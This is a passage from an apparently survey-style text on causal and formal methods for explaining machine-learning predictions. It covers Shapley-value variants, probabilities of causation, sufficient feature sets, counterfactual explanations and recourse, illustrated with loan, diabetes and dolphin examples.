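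Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, group sets of features that have equal values. For any set, they find the smallest equivalent set by dropping each feature that can affect the outcome only through other members, and the largest by adding every feature that the set already cuts off from the outcome. All the sets in between have the same value. Their algorithm starts with the full set and removes features to find every group, so its running time depends on the number of groups. That number ranges from about d for a chain of d features to 2^d when every feature affects the outcome directly. When there are too many groups, a sampling version evaluates a new group each time.

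Across 156 real datasets, the number of groups was often far below 2^d. Witter and colleagues had no true causal graphs for these datasets, so they learned graphs from the data and treated them as correct. The experiment therefore measures how much grouping reduces computation, but not whether the attributions are true.

They also prove that do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each feature alone is identifiable. For 20 features, an analyst can run 20 checks before training anything, instead of finding a problem partway through as many as a million sets of features. The loan example needs two checks. If unrecorded family wealth influenced both jobs and repayment, v(job) would not be identifiable. The analyst then couldn't compute a do-Shapley value for either feature without further assumptions, even though the effect of the degree alone would still be identifiable.

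### Breakfast and diabetes

A feature that doesn't cause the outcome gets a do-Shapley value of 0, however well it predicts. This is awkward for medical diagnosis, where many features are effects of the disease. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + U

Here G is the patient's blood glucose, C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes. C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and is independent of Y.

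Suppose the glucose reading is 135. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of diabetes:

| What the doctor knows about breakfast | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% |
| C = 20 | over 99% |
| C = 60 | 66% |
| C = 100 | 0.3% |

A large breakfast accounts for the high reading, so the doctor no longer needs diabetes to explain it. This effect is called explaining away. It occurs because glucose is a collider, a variable with arrows from two causes. Once someone knows the value of a collider, learning about one cause changes the probability of the other, even if the causes are independent. The resulting association is called collider bias. Breakfast is a suppressor variable, like the noise sensor that helps a model remove noise from another sensor's signal.

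Conditional Shapley values of the real outcome, with v(S) = E[Y | S], include this association. For a patient with a glucose reading of 135 and a breakfast of 100, adding breakfast first doesn't change the probability of diabetes, but adding it after glucose lowers the probability from 0.37 to 0.003. Breakfast's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, about −0.18. This value correctly describes the evidence, but it doesn't show that large breakfasts protect against diabetes.

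Do-Shapley values rule out that conclusion but give both features 0, because neither breakfast nor the glucose level causes diabetes in this example. *cc-Shapley* finds the same problem with intrinsic causal contributions, which credit each variable only with the information it adds to what it inherits from its causes (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2024, *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*). Causal Shapley values of a model's score have the opposite problem of still giving large breakfasts a negative value, because an accurate model lowers its prediction for them.

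Martin and Haufe's solution is to observe the feature they are scoring but set the other features by intervention. The contribution of feature j in the context of a set S becomes

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and averaging these contributions with the usual Shapley weights gives the causal context Shapley value, or cc-Shapley value. If a doctor set the patient's glucose directly, the level would no longer reflect either breakfast or diabetes. Learning about breakfast would then reveal nothing about diabetes, so breakfast gets 0. Martin and Haufe prove more generally that a feature gets 0 if the causal graph has no open path between it and the outcome. Intervening on the context removes arrows, which cannot open a path that was closed.

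However, cc-Shapley values lose symmetry and generally don't add up to the total. For the patient above, glucose gets about 0.04 and breakfast gets 0, although the patient's probability of diabetes is about 0.15 below average. A doctor who saw only the scores might think the results pointed slightly toward diabetes.

They are also not purely causal, because the feature being scored is only observed. Glucose therefore gets credit as a sign of diabetes, but A's job also gets 0.16 toward repayment instead of 0.06, because having a job is evidence of having a degree.

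| Method, for applicant A | What it explains | Degree | Job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | Score | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Causal Shapley value | Score | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Conditional Shapley value | Repayment | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| do-Shapley value | Repayment | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| cc-Shapley value | Repayment | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

In a more complex simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes but got negative conditional Shapley values, because glucose and average blood sugar were colliders. Its cc-Shapley values were positive. Martin and Haufe also analyzed protein measurements from real cells. The protein PKC had a slight positive association with the target protein. Its conditional values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values were positive. This fits their account of collider bias, but nobody knows the correct scores for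 those cells. The cc-Shapley method needs a causal graph and assumes no hidden common causes. It also requires fitting two models for every feature and context, so it quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

### Dividing credit between actions

Policymakers often want to compare specific actions instead of features. *CAS* (Georgiades and Varnava, 2026) starts with a list of possible actions, each with a baseline and a target level. It applies Shapley's formula to the expected outcome when some actions are at their target level and the rest stay at their baseline.

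For applicant B, the actions could be providing a degree and providing a job. B's chance of repaying is 0.15. It would rise to 0.65 with only a degree, 0.35 with only a job, and 0.85 with both. The degree therefore contributes 0.5 and the job 0.2. The Causal Attribution Score (CAS) is each action's share of the total size of the contributions, so the degree scores 71% and the job 29%.

These shares ignore direction. If one action raised the outcome by 0.3 and another lowered it by 0.3, each would score 50%, even though they would cancel out. Georgiades and Varnava therefore add a signed version, and they advise keeping the original contributions when choosing an action. For a whole population, they average the shares, either weighting each person equally or giving more weight to people with larger effects. The second average gives more credit to an action that rarely matters but has a large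 effect when it does.

In simulations with three interacting actions, CAS had an average error of 0.107, compared with 0.173 for scores that considered each action alone. The advantage disappeared when the actions didn't interact, as expected, because each action then has a separate effect. CAS picked the most important action in 80% of cases, compared with 78% for the simpler scores, so it offered little gain to someone who only wants to know which action matters most.

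A related score, Feature-CAS, ranks the characteristics that explain why a treatment affects some people more than others. Georgiades and Varnava compared it with SHAP on data about American 401(k) retirement plans. Having an individual retirement account ranked second in SHAP's explanation of predicted financial assets, but seventh in Feature-CAS's explanation of differences in the estimated effect of 401(k) eligibility. In an experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, having exactly one dependent ranked 13th with SHAP and second with Feature-CAS.

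SHAP attributes the model's score, while Feature-CAS attributes the real outcome, so a difference in their rankings doesn't show that either is wrong. The causal estimates behind Feature-CAS were unstable, however. For one typical participant in the bonus experiment, the estimated effect on the logarithm of unemployment duration was −0.07 in the main run but averaged −0.15 over five reruns with different random splits of the data.

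### Learning causal effects from simulated worlds

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, estimate causal effects from a table of records without asking the user for a causal graph. For each feature, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they want to know

τ = ( E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)] ) / standard deviation of Y

In the loan example, 1 means having the degree or job and −1 means not having it. The repayment rate would be 0.83 if everyone had a degree and 0.17 if no one did, and the standard deviation of repayment is 0.5, so τ for the degree is (0.83 − 0.17) / 0.5 = 1.32. For the job, τ is (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.4. Both values describe the population, so they are the same for applicants A and B.

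FADO is a prior-fitted network, a neural network that learns to do statistical inference by practicing on simulated datasets. Its training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random SCM from one of 11 families, some of which include hidden common causes.
2. Use it to simulate a table of ordinary records.
3. Calculate the true τ for every feature, which is possible because the SCM is known.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error of its predictions of τ from the table alone.

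After training, the network reads a new table and estimates τ for every feature at once.

This procedure approximates Bayesian inference, with the random choice of SCMs acting as the prior. Many SCMs could have produced a given table. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the posterior mean, which is the average of τ across these SCMs, weighted by each SCM's probability given the table. The network learns to estimate this mean without listing the possible SCMs or calculating their probabilities.

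More records bring the posterior mean closer to the truth only if the SCMs that fit the data agree about the effects. Suppose a prior gives equal weight to the two SCMs that give probabilities of 5/8 and 1/4. An ideal network trained to predict this probability would output the average, 7/16, which is wrong under either SCM. Flaxman and colleagues' result also applies to a perfectly trained network, so it doesn't limit the errors of the one they built.

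On simulated datasets with five features, FADO's estimates had correlations of 0.79 to 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.48 to 0.64 for SHAP. This comparison favors FADO, which practiced on the same families of SCMs and, unlike SHAP, estimates exactly this quantity. A set of smaller tests shows more clearly where the two differ:

| Role of the feature | True effect | FADO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
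| Direct cause of the outcome | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Cause that acts only through another feature | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Shares a recorded cause with the outcome | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Effect of the outcome | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Common effect of the outcome and another feature | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

SHAP gave high scores to variables caused by the outcome because they are useful for prediction. FADO correctly gave them scores of almost 0, but it estimated the effects of the real causes at only about half their true size. Flaxman and colleagues therefore recommend FADO for ranking features and separating causes from non-causes, but not for measuring effect sizes.

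They also compared FADO with do-Shapley values computed from the true SCM. In the three families without hidden common causes, FADO's correlation with τ was slightly higher. Do-Shapley values measure something different from τ, so a lower correlation doesn't make them inaccurate. In the two families with hidden common causes, the do-Shapley values correlated more strongly with τ than FADO did, at 0.94 against 0.80 in one family and 0.98 against 0.91 in the other.

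FADO did worse on data from a real marketing experiment that randomly chose which customers received an e-mail. The outcome was whether a customer visited the website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that was the outcome plus noise, so changing it could not affect the outcome. SHAP ranked this column first, and FADO also gave it a large effect, 1.03. FADO estimated the effect of the e-mail at −0.01, which the team said was too low. On 124 other randomized trials, its estimates correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, compared with 0.96 for CausalPFN, a network designed to estimate the effect of one known treatment.

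FADO's intervals are also unreliable. In simulations, its nominal 95% intervals contained between 39% and 82% of the true effects, depending on the type of data. But estimates with wider intervals tended to have larger errors, so the intervals can still help users decide which estimates to distrust.

### Does every explanation need the true causal model?

Karimi argues that disagreements between explanation methods persist because researchers ignore the causal model that would settle them. The failures in this section partly support this claim. An analyst could not determine the direction of causation from data about breakfasts and glucose alone, however much there was, and a score that ignores that direction can easily mislead. According to Flaxman and colleagues, a May 2026 report by Lee, Plečko and Bareinboim proves that no method can meet all of the report's requirements for explanations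 without making causal assumptions.

Karimi's theorems go further and require the true SCM itself, but mostly by definition, because an answer counts as correct only if it matches that SCM. Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares the true SCM to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor, which researchers approximate but never have. The comparison is a fair defense of the true SCM as an ideal, but it doesn't show that someone with one particular question needs it.

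Questions about causes in the world can often be answered without a fully specified SCM. For example, the do-Shapley values of 0.29 and 0.06 can be computed from the loan graph and the probabilities in the records, without knowing the SCM's exact functions.

For questions about f alone, the code is already the causal model. Karimi accepts that a neural network has its own SCM, with its layers as variables. But the proof of necessity treats the question "How does the model transform inputs into outputs?" as if the analyst had only records of inputs and outputs, and so lists hidden common causes and reverse causation as risks. These are real problems for an analyst who wants to know what makes people repay, but not for a bank that can run its own formula to see how it works.

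Having the code doesn't make a large network understandable, though. A complete causal model of its billions of connections would answer any question about a single calculation, but nobody could read it, so it may be useless as an explanation. Karimi makes a similar point about SCMs whose variables are pixels, and calls for causal models with fewer, recognizable variables.

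## Necessary and sufficient conditions for a prediction

An explanation can also state a condition instead of a set of scores. The bank approves everyone with a steady job, so applicant A's job is sufficient for the approval. It rejects everyone without one, so the job is also necessary. Anyone can check both statements by running the formula. The degree is harder to judge because it can affect the decision only by helping A find a job, and neither the formula nor the bank's records show whether A would have found one without the degree.

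### Would A have had the job without the degree?

Judea Pearl defined three probabilities for such questions, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far data can determine them. For a possible cause and an outcome:

- the probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, in a case where both happened;
- the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the outcome would have happened with the cause, in a case where neither happened;
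- the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of the whole population for whom the outcome would happen with the cause but not without it.

Each probability compares two versions of the same person, only one of which exists. In the loan example, people fall into four types. The last two columns of this table each describe a population that fits the example.

| Type | Job with a degree? | Job without a degree? | Population 1 | Population 2 |
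|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always employed | yes | yes | 10% | 0% |
| Helped by a degree | yes | no | 80% | 90% |
| Hurt by a degree | no | yes | 0% | 10% |
| Never employed | no | no | 10% | 0% |

A degree could hurt someone if, say, local employers avoid overqualified applicants. In both populations, 90% of people with a degree have a job, compared with 10% of those without one. A randomized trial of degrees would produce the same two figures in each population, so its results would not distinguish them either.

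Nothing else affects both the degree and the job, so each type is equally common among people with and without degrees. Applicant A has a degree and a job, and must therefore be either always employed or helped. If h is the share of people whom a degree would hurt, the helped make up 0.8 + h of the population, and the helped and always employed together make up 0.9. So

PN = (0.8 + h) / 0.9

Since h can be anything from 0 to 0.1, PN lies between 8/9 and 1. This is the probability that, without the degree, A would not have had the job and the bank would have rejected A.

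Applicant B has neither the degree nor the job, and so must be either helped or never employed. The probabilities of these two types also add up to 0.9. If B had the degree, the probability that B would also have the job, and with it the approval, would be between 8/9 and 1.

More generally, let p₁ be the probability of the outcome with the cause and p₀ the probability without it. If the cause and the outcome have no hidden common cause and p₁ is at least p₀, then

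(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

For PS, the denominator is 1 − p₀ instead of p₁. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can tighten these bounds without stronger assumptions.

The range for the degree is narrow because degrees have a large effect on jobs. The job's effect on repayment is weaker. Among people with a degree, 85% repay if they have a job and 65% if they don't, so if A repays the loan, the chance that A would have defaulted without the job is between 24% and 41%. The job was therefore probably not necessary for the repayment, though it was certainly necessary for the approval.

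The lower bound also equals 1 − p₀/p₁, so PN is above 0.5 when p₁ is more than twice p₀. Courts have often held a defendant responsible for an illness if exposure to the defendant's product more than doubles the risk. In that case, the illness probably would not have occurred without the exposure. This reasoning fails if a hidden factor affects both exposure and illness.

### What narrows the range

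One extra assumption is monotonicity, which here means that having a degree never causes anyone to be rejected for a job. It sets h to 0 and gives exactly 8/9 for both applicants.

In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, Galhotra and Halpern (2024) obtain a single value by assuming instead that a person's outcome with the cause is independent of their outcome without it. The share of people helped by a degree is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and PN is 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9. They consider this assumption reasonable when the analyst can observe everything that directly affects the outcome, but not when an unrecorded factor affects the outcome both with and without the cause. In the loan example, good health would help people find work with or without a degree, so the assumption looks doubtful.

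If unrecorded family wealth influenced both degrees and jobs, the records alone would put no limits on PN or PS. Combining the records with an experiment can help. The job's PNS for repayment is the share of people who would repay with a job but default without one. In an experiment that assigned jobs at random, 60% would repay with a job and 40% without, which puts the PNS between 0.2 and 0.6. Adding the bank's ordinary records lowers the upper limit to 0.4. Calculating the limits separately for people with and without a degree, then averaging them, lowers it to 0.35.

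*Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites a proof that averaging over groups in this way never widens the limits, provided the cause doesn't affect the grouping variable. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the limits by ruling out possibilities that conflict with the known part of the causal graph.

For images, the analyst also has to produce the counterfactual input. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues study a classifier that labels faces as attractive in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022). To find how often baldness would reverse a positive label, they use a pretrained image generator to make a balder version of each face and run the classifier on it. This gives a single number instead of a range because the generator supplies the functions that the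 data don't determine. When the generator changes one attribute, others change too. Alipour and colleagues see this as a sign of realism, but it could also reflect correlations in the generator's training photographs.

### Necessity and sufficiency without counterfactuals

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define both terms as ordinary conditional probabilities. The analyst chooses a distribution of inputs, called the context, and a factor, such as "has a job". Then

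sufficiency = P(model gives the outcome | factor holds)

necessity = P(factor holds | model gives the outcome)

When the context is all applicants and the outcome is approval, the job scores 1 for both sufficiency and necessity. The degree scores 0.9 for sufficiency, because 90% of applicants with a degree get approved, and 0.9 for necessity, because 90% of approved applicants have a degree.

The degree's necessity of 0.9 happens to fall within Pearl's range but measures something different. If wealth led to both degrees and jobs, and degrees had no effect on jobs, 90% of approved applicants would still have a degree, but Pearl's PN would be 0 because A would have had the job anyway. Watson and colleagues can reproduce Pearl's values by building the context from counterfactual cases, but this requires the same causal knowledge as before.

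The LENS algorithm starts with a list of factors and an order of preference, such as fewer features before more. It estimates each factor's sufficiency from samples and keeps those that reach a threshold, unless a preferred version of the same factor has already reached it. It then reports what share of the cases with that outcome are covered by the factors it kept. In the loan example, with a threshold of 0.95, LENS would keep only the job, which covers every approval.

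Shapley values are closely related to sufficiency. If the output is a yes-or-no decision, v(S) is the probability that fixing the features in S produces a yes. A Shapley value therefore averages how much a feature adds to sufficiency across every possible set of the other features, including sets that nobody would offer as an explanation. Watson and colleagues compared the features that SHAP ranked highest with the best set of the same size found by LENS. On German credit data and on spam e-mails, the LENS sets had higher sufficiency at every size from one to nine. This was almost guaranteed, because LENS searches for sets with high sufficiency, but it shows that the top few SHAP features are often not the most sufficient set of their size.

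Watson and colleagues also compared LENS with DiCE, which generates several altered inputs that receive a different prediction. LENS found smaller changes than DiCE in the vast majority of 50 census cases. LENS checks every combination of features, which is impossible for images or long texts. For the e-mails, they first grouped the words into about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

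In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal and Tan (2020) tested whether the top features from LIME and SHAP were necessary, by changing only those features to see if the prediction changed, and whether they were sufficient, by holding them fixed and changing the rest. On census and German credit data, the top three features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. Changing the other features reversed the prediction more often than changing the top three did, which is less surprising given that the other features outnumber them. In a hospital-admission model with over 200 features, DiCE ranked triage measurements highest, LIME the patient's main complaint, and SHAP demographic features.

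### When either feature would have been enough

Suppose the bank switched to a rule that approves anyone who has a degree or a job. Applicant A has both, so removing either one alone would not change the approval. Under a simple "but for" test, a feature is a cause only if the outcome would have changed without it, so neither feature counts as a cause of the approval.

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a definition that avoids this, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if:

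1. the facts and the outcome both occurred;
2. changing the facts would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had;
3. no smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

A would be rejected if both the degree and the job were changed, but not if only one were. The actual cause is therefore the pair, and each feature is part of it. For an applicant with only a job, the job alone is the actual cause. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) uses a related measure, the degree of responsibility, which is lower when a fact makes a difference only together with others. Each of A's features has a responsibility of 1/2.

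Holding other variables fixed matters when variables affect each other. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the simple test. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is the actual cause.

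Chockler and Halpern call a set of facts an explanation if it guarantees the outcome in every case under consideration, contains part of an actual cause, and includes nothing unnecessary. Under the "degree or job" rule, "A has a job" and "A has a degree" are separate explanations. Mothilal and Tan's version requires some part of the explanation to be a complete cause by itself, so only the two facts together count as an explanation. Chockler and Halpern object that a classifier may recognize a cat from its ears and nose or from its tail and hind paws, and that either set of features should count as an explanation.

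If the inputs don't affect each other and can take any combination of values, every minimal set that guarantees the output provably contains part of an actual cause. An analyst who wants to explain only the function f can then look for these sets without testing for causes.

Guarantees for every image are rare, so Chockler and Halpern also allow explanations that hold with high probability. This creates a problem for labels such as "no tumor", because tumors are so rare that fixing almost any single pixel leaves "no tumor" very likely, and that pixel would then count as an explanation. They therefore consider only scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumor, and require probabilities very close to 1. The explanation must then include pixels from all the likely tumor sites. Their paper doesn't test this on a real classifier. They also note that existing tools cannot explain absences,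 because these tools first rank the pixels by importance, and no pixel is more important than the others when a tumor could be anywhere.

A sufficient set of pixels may preserve an image's label but not the model's confidence in it. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) shows a set that keeps the label with a confidence of 0.04. In another example, keeping the original confidence required 82% of the image.

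### Feature sets that secure a decision

Many methods drop the language of causes and look for sufficient feature sets. In the definition that Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use, a set S is δ-sufficient for the prediction f(x) if

P( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

Here z is a random input that agrees with x on the features in S, and f returns a decision. As with Shapley values, the answer depends on where the other features come from. For applicant A, the probability of approval is:

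| Features fixed at A's values | Others drawn from people who share those values | Others drawn from the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Degree | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Job | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If δ is 0.9 and the analyst conditions on the known values, the degree is a sufficient set by itself, even though the bank's formula ignores it. This result, like the degree's conditional Shapley value, reflects who gets approved rather than how the formula works. If δ is raised to 0.95, only the job is sufficient by itself.

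Setting δ to 1 gives the strict definition of sufficiency from earlier, and researchers call the resulting sets logic-based explanations. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes how to compute them. A program translates the model into logical constraints and uses an automated solver to search for an input that matches the original on S but gets a different decision. If none exists, S is sufficient. To find a set with no unnecessary features, the program starts with all the features and goes through them one by one, dropping each feature if the rest are still sufficient without it.

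One of Marques-Silva's examples is a list of rules for recognizing dolphins. An animal with gills is not a dolphin. Failing that, an animal with many teeth is one. Failing that, an animal of length 4 is not, and every other animal is. Take an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5, which the rules classify as a dolphin:

- The program can't drop the gills, because an animal with gills would not be a dolphin.
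- It can drop the teeth, because an animal with no gills and a length of 5 is a dolphin with many teeth or few.
- It can drop the beak, which no rule mentions.
- It can't drop the length, because a length of 4 with few teeth would change the answer.

"No gills and a length of 5" therefore guarantees the prediction. Marques-Silva points out that even models people regard as easy to read need this kind of analysis, because the path through a decision tree can contain many conditions that don't affect the prediction.

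Anchors, introduced in 2018 by the creators of LIME, are the best-known method for lower thresholds. An anchor is a short rule that should keep the prediction unchanged for at least a chosen share of the inputs that satisfy it. The algorithm adds conditions one at a time and tests the most promising rules on randomly altered inputs. It guarantees that the rule reaches the required share with high probability, 90% by default. In Watson and colleagues' test on 100 German credit cases, anchors missed a target of 0.9 in 14 cases, while LENS missed it in none. Since the default setting allows a 10% failure rate, 14 failures are not strong evidence against the guarantee.

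A bigger limitation is that the guarantee covers only the altered inputs, which may look nothing like real ones. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) measured this by training a model of the data distribution. For a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 5s, anchors with a target of 0.95 kept the prediction unchanged only 66% of the time on average under that distribution. The paper's proposed method reached 86% with the same number of pixels and 99% with ten, though it had the advantage of using the same distribution as the test. On census data with 11 features, anchors reached 98%.

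Their method doesn't maximize the probability of the same decision, because computing it is hard even for very simple models. It maximizes the expected score instead, which also puts a lower limit on that probability:

P(same decision) > (expected score − threshold) / (highest possible score − threshold)

When applicant A's degree is fixed, the expected score is 0.74, the approval threshold is 0.5 and the highest possible score is 0.8. The lower bound on the probability of approval is therefore (0.74 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.8, while the true probability is 0.9.

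Explanations are shorter when they don't have to guarantee the decision. In the census data, a guarantee (δ = 1) required fixing 39% of the features on average, while fixing 18% kept the decision unchanged about 95% of the time.

### Why short explanations are hard to find

For δ = 1, fixing another feature never breaks a guarantee, so dropping features one by one finds a minimal set. For lower thresholds, fixing a feature can reduce the probability. For example, a bank rejects an applicant who has a degree but no job. With nothing fixed, the probability of rejection is 0.5. Fixing the degree lowers it to 0.1, because most people with a degree have a job. A set can therefore fall below the threshold after losing any one feature but meet it again after losing two, so the only sure way to know whether a smaller set is sufficient is to check them all.

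The order in which an algorithm drops features also matters. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example using a decision tree with three features and a threshold of 0.7. Dropping feature 3 first leaves a set with a probability of 0.75. Dropping either remaining feature would lower the probability to 0.6 or less, so the search stops with two features, even though feature 3 alone meets the threshold with a probability of exactly 0.7.

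Izza and colleagues settle for sets of features that stop being sufficient if any single feature is removed. They cite earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of such sets contained no smaller sufficient set. For one type of neural network, explanations were a third to two thirds shorter when the required probability of getting the same prediction was set below 1.

Finding the shortest explanation, meaning the smallest sufficient set, is NP-hard for a decision tree even when δ = 1, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. With lower thresholds, even finding a sufficient set that contains no smaller one is NP-hard for a tree. For neural networks, the problem combines searching over sets with counting the inputs that agree with each one.

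Bassan and colleagues show that explaining the model as a whole is much easier than explaining one prediction. They average the probability that the decision stays the same over all inputs. In the loan example, fixing the degree gives a probability of 0.9 for the 90% of applicants whose employment is typical for their education and 0.1 for the other 10%, an average of 0.82. Fixing nothing gives 0.5, so the average rises even though the probability fell for the applicant with a degree but no job. They prove that fixing another feature never lowers the average. Dropping features one at a time therefore works again, and it runs in polynomial time for any efficiently computable model if the distribution is a fixed dataset.

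For a single prediction by a neural network or a tree ensemble, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a sufficient set of features from which none can be removed, unless P = NP. Nor can such an algorithm approximate the smallest sufficient set to within a bounded factor. The positive results are for sets that work well on average, and they won't help a rejected applicant much because such a set can fail for that applicant.

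### From sets to weighted conditions

A sufficient set shows which features matter but not how much or in which direction. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) extend the idea to short linear formulas. In one of their examples, the explanation splits a customer's 8% interest rate into −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history. Like Shapley values, the contributions add up to the prediction, but the user can limit the explanation to k features.

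Their guarantee covers all inputs for which the formula gives the same total as it does for the customer. Its error measures how far the model's outputs for those inputs differ from its output for the customer. This group can be larger than the one a sufficient set describes, because the total stays the same when one condition gets worse and another improves by the same amount.

Minimizing this error is also intractable for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues fit the formula to the model's outputs on inputs near the customer's. They prove that

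error of the guarantee ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × error of the fit

where σ controls how closely the inputs cluster around the customer. With five features and σ = 0, which makes all inputs equally likely, the factor is 32, so even a good fit promises little. With σ = 3 it is about 1.3, but the guarantee then mostly covers customers who differ in very few features. In tests, their formulas had a lower guarantee error than LIME's, which also often failed to reproduce the prediction they were explaining.

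### What a sufficient set adds to a Shapley value

Suppose a bank could use one of two rules, one that approves applicants with a degree or a job and one that requires both. Applicant A passes under either rule. The marginal Shapley values for the decision are 0.225 for each feature under the first rule and 0.275 for each under the second. A user who saw only two equal, positive scores could not tell which rule the bank was using. The sufficient sets distinguish the rules, because either feature alone guarantees approval under the first, but only the two together do under the second.

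A sufficient set also applies to other people. If a steady job guarantees approval, the next applicant with a steady job can expect to be approved, but knowing that the job contributed 0.3 to an earlier prediction would not tell them what to expect. Bassan and colleagues cite several studies in which people predicted a model's behavior better from sufficient conditions than from additive scores. The logic-based counterexamples to Shapley values described earlier also depend on the difference between scores and sufficient conditions, since a feature can have a large score without belonging to any minimal sufficient set.

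A feature's sufficiency can depend on how common different inputs are. If a recession left only 60% of degree holders with a job, the degree's sufficiency for approval would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, although the bank had not changed its formula. The job's sufficiency would still be 1, because having a job guarantees approval for every possible input. However, an explanation that must hold for every possible input may need extra features just to rule out applicants who could never exist. Marques-Silva describes research that excludes impossible inputs, which can shorten the explanation. Someone then has to specify which inputs are impossible, and the guarantee no longer covers any applicant wrongly excluded.

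## Counterfactual explanations and advice on how to change a decision

Applicant B may care more about how to get approved than about why the bank rejected the application. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar application that the bank would have approved, and the bank can find one using only its formula. Advising B on recourse, an action B can take to get approved, also requires knowing how that action would affect B's other circumstances, which the formula doesn't show.

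### The nearest approved application

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining a rejection by the most similar input that the model would accept. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, write this as an optimization problem:

minimize distance(x, x_F) subject to f(x) ≥ 0.5

Here x_F is the applicant's actual input and x ranges over all possible inputs. For applicant B, the two inputs that reach the threshold are a steady job without a degree and a steady job with a degree. The first differs from B's application in only one feature, so the explanation is "if you had had a steady job, the bank would have approved you".

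A counterfactual explanation is certain to be true of the current model, because the analyst has run the model on the changed input. If the search covers every input, it also guarantees that no input closer to the original would reverse the decision. Shapley values can't establish with certainty which change would reverse it.

The closest counterfactual depends on the distance measure. If the bank approved anyone with a degree or a job, either one would get B approved, and whoever designed the distance measure would determine which one B heard about. A search that treats the job as a continuous number would return an applicant with half a job, who scores exactly 0.5. Researchers therefore often require the counterfactual to be plausible and feasible, or ask for several different ones.

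### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 of the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only her score and that certain sociodemographic data had equal weight in it. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose much more, including the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores calculated with the same rule.

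According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result "could in particular be appropriate". Giving her only the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to an authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

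The court thus treats counterfactual information as one suitable kind of explanation, but doesn't require it or mention the nearest counterfactual. The aim is to let people understand and challenge a decision, which is different from advising them. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) draw the same distinction in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*. Suppose a model overestimates someone's risk of COVID because of their country of origin. Telling them that their predicted risk would have been lower with a different country of origin gives them what they need to contest the decision, but is useless as advice.

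### How one change leads to others

Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) show in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* how a counterfactual explanation can fail as advice. A lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so the nearest counterfactual that changes only income raises it by 0.5. But people who earn more tend to spend more. If each extra unit of income raises spending by α, the gap between income and spending grows by only 1 − α per unit, and the applicant needs a raise of 0.5 / (1 − α). If α is 0.5, the raise needed is 1, twice the original advice. If α is 1 or more, no raise is enough.

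Causal recourse therefore searches over actions instead of inputs:

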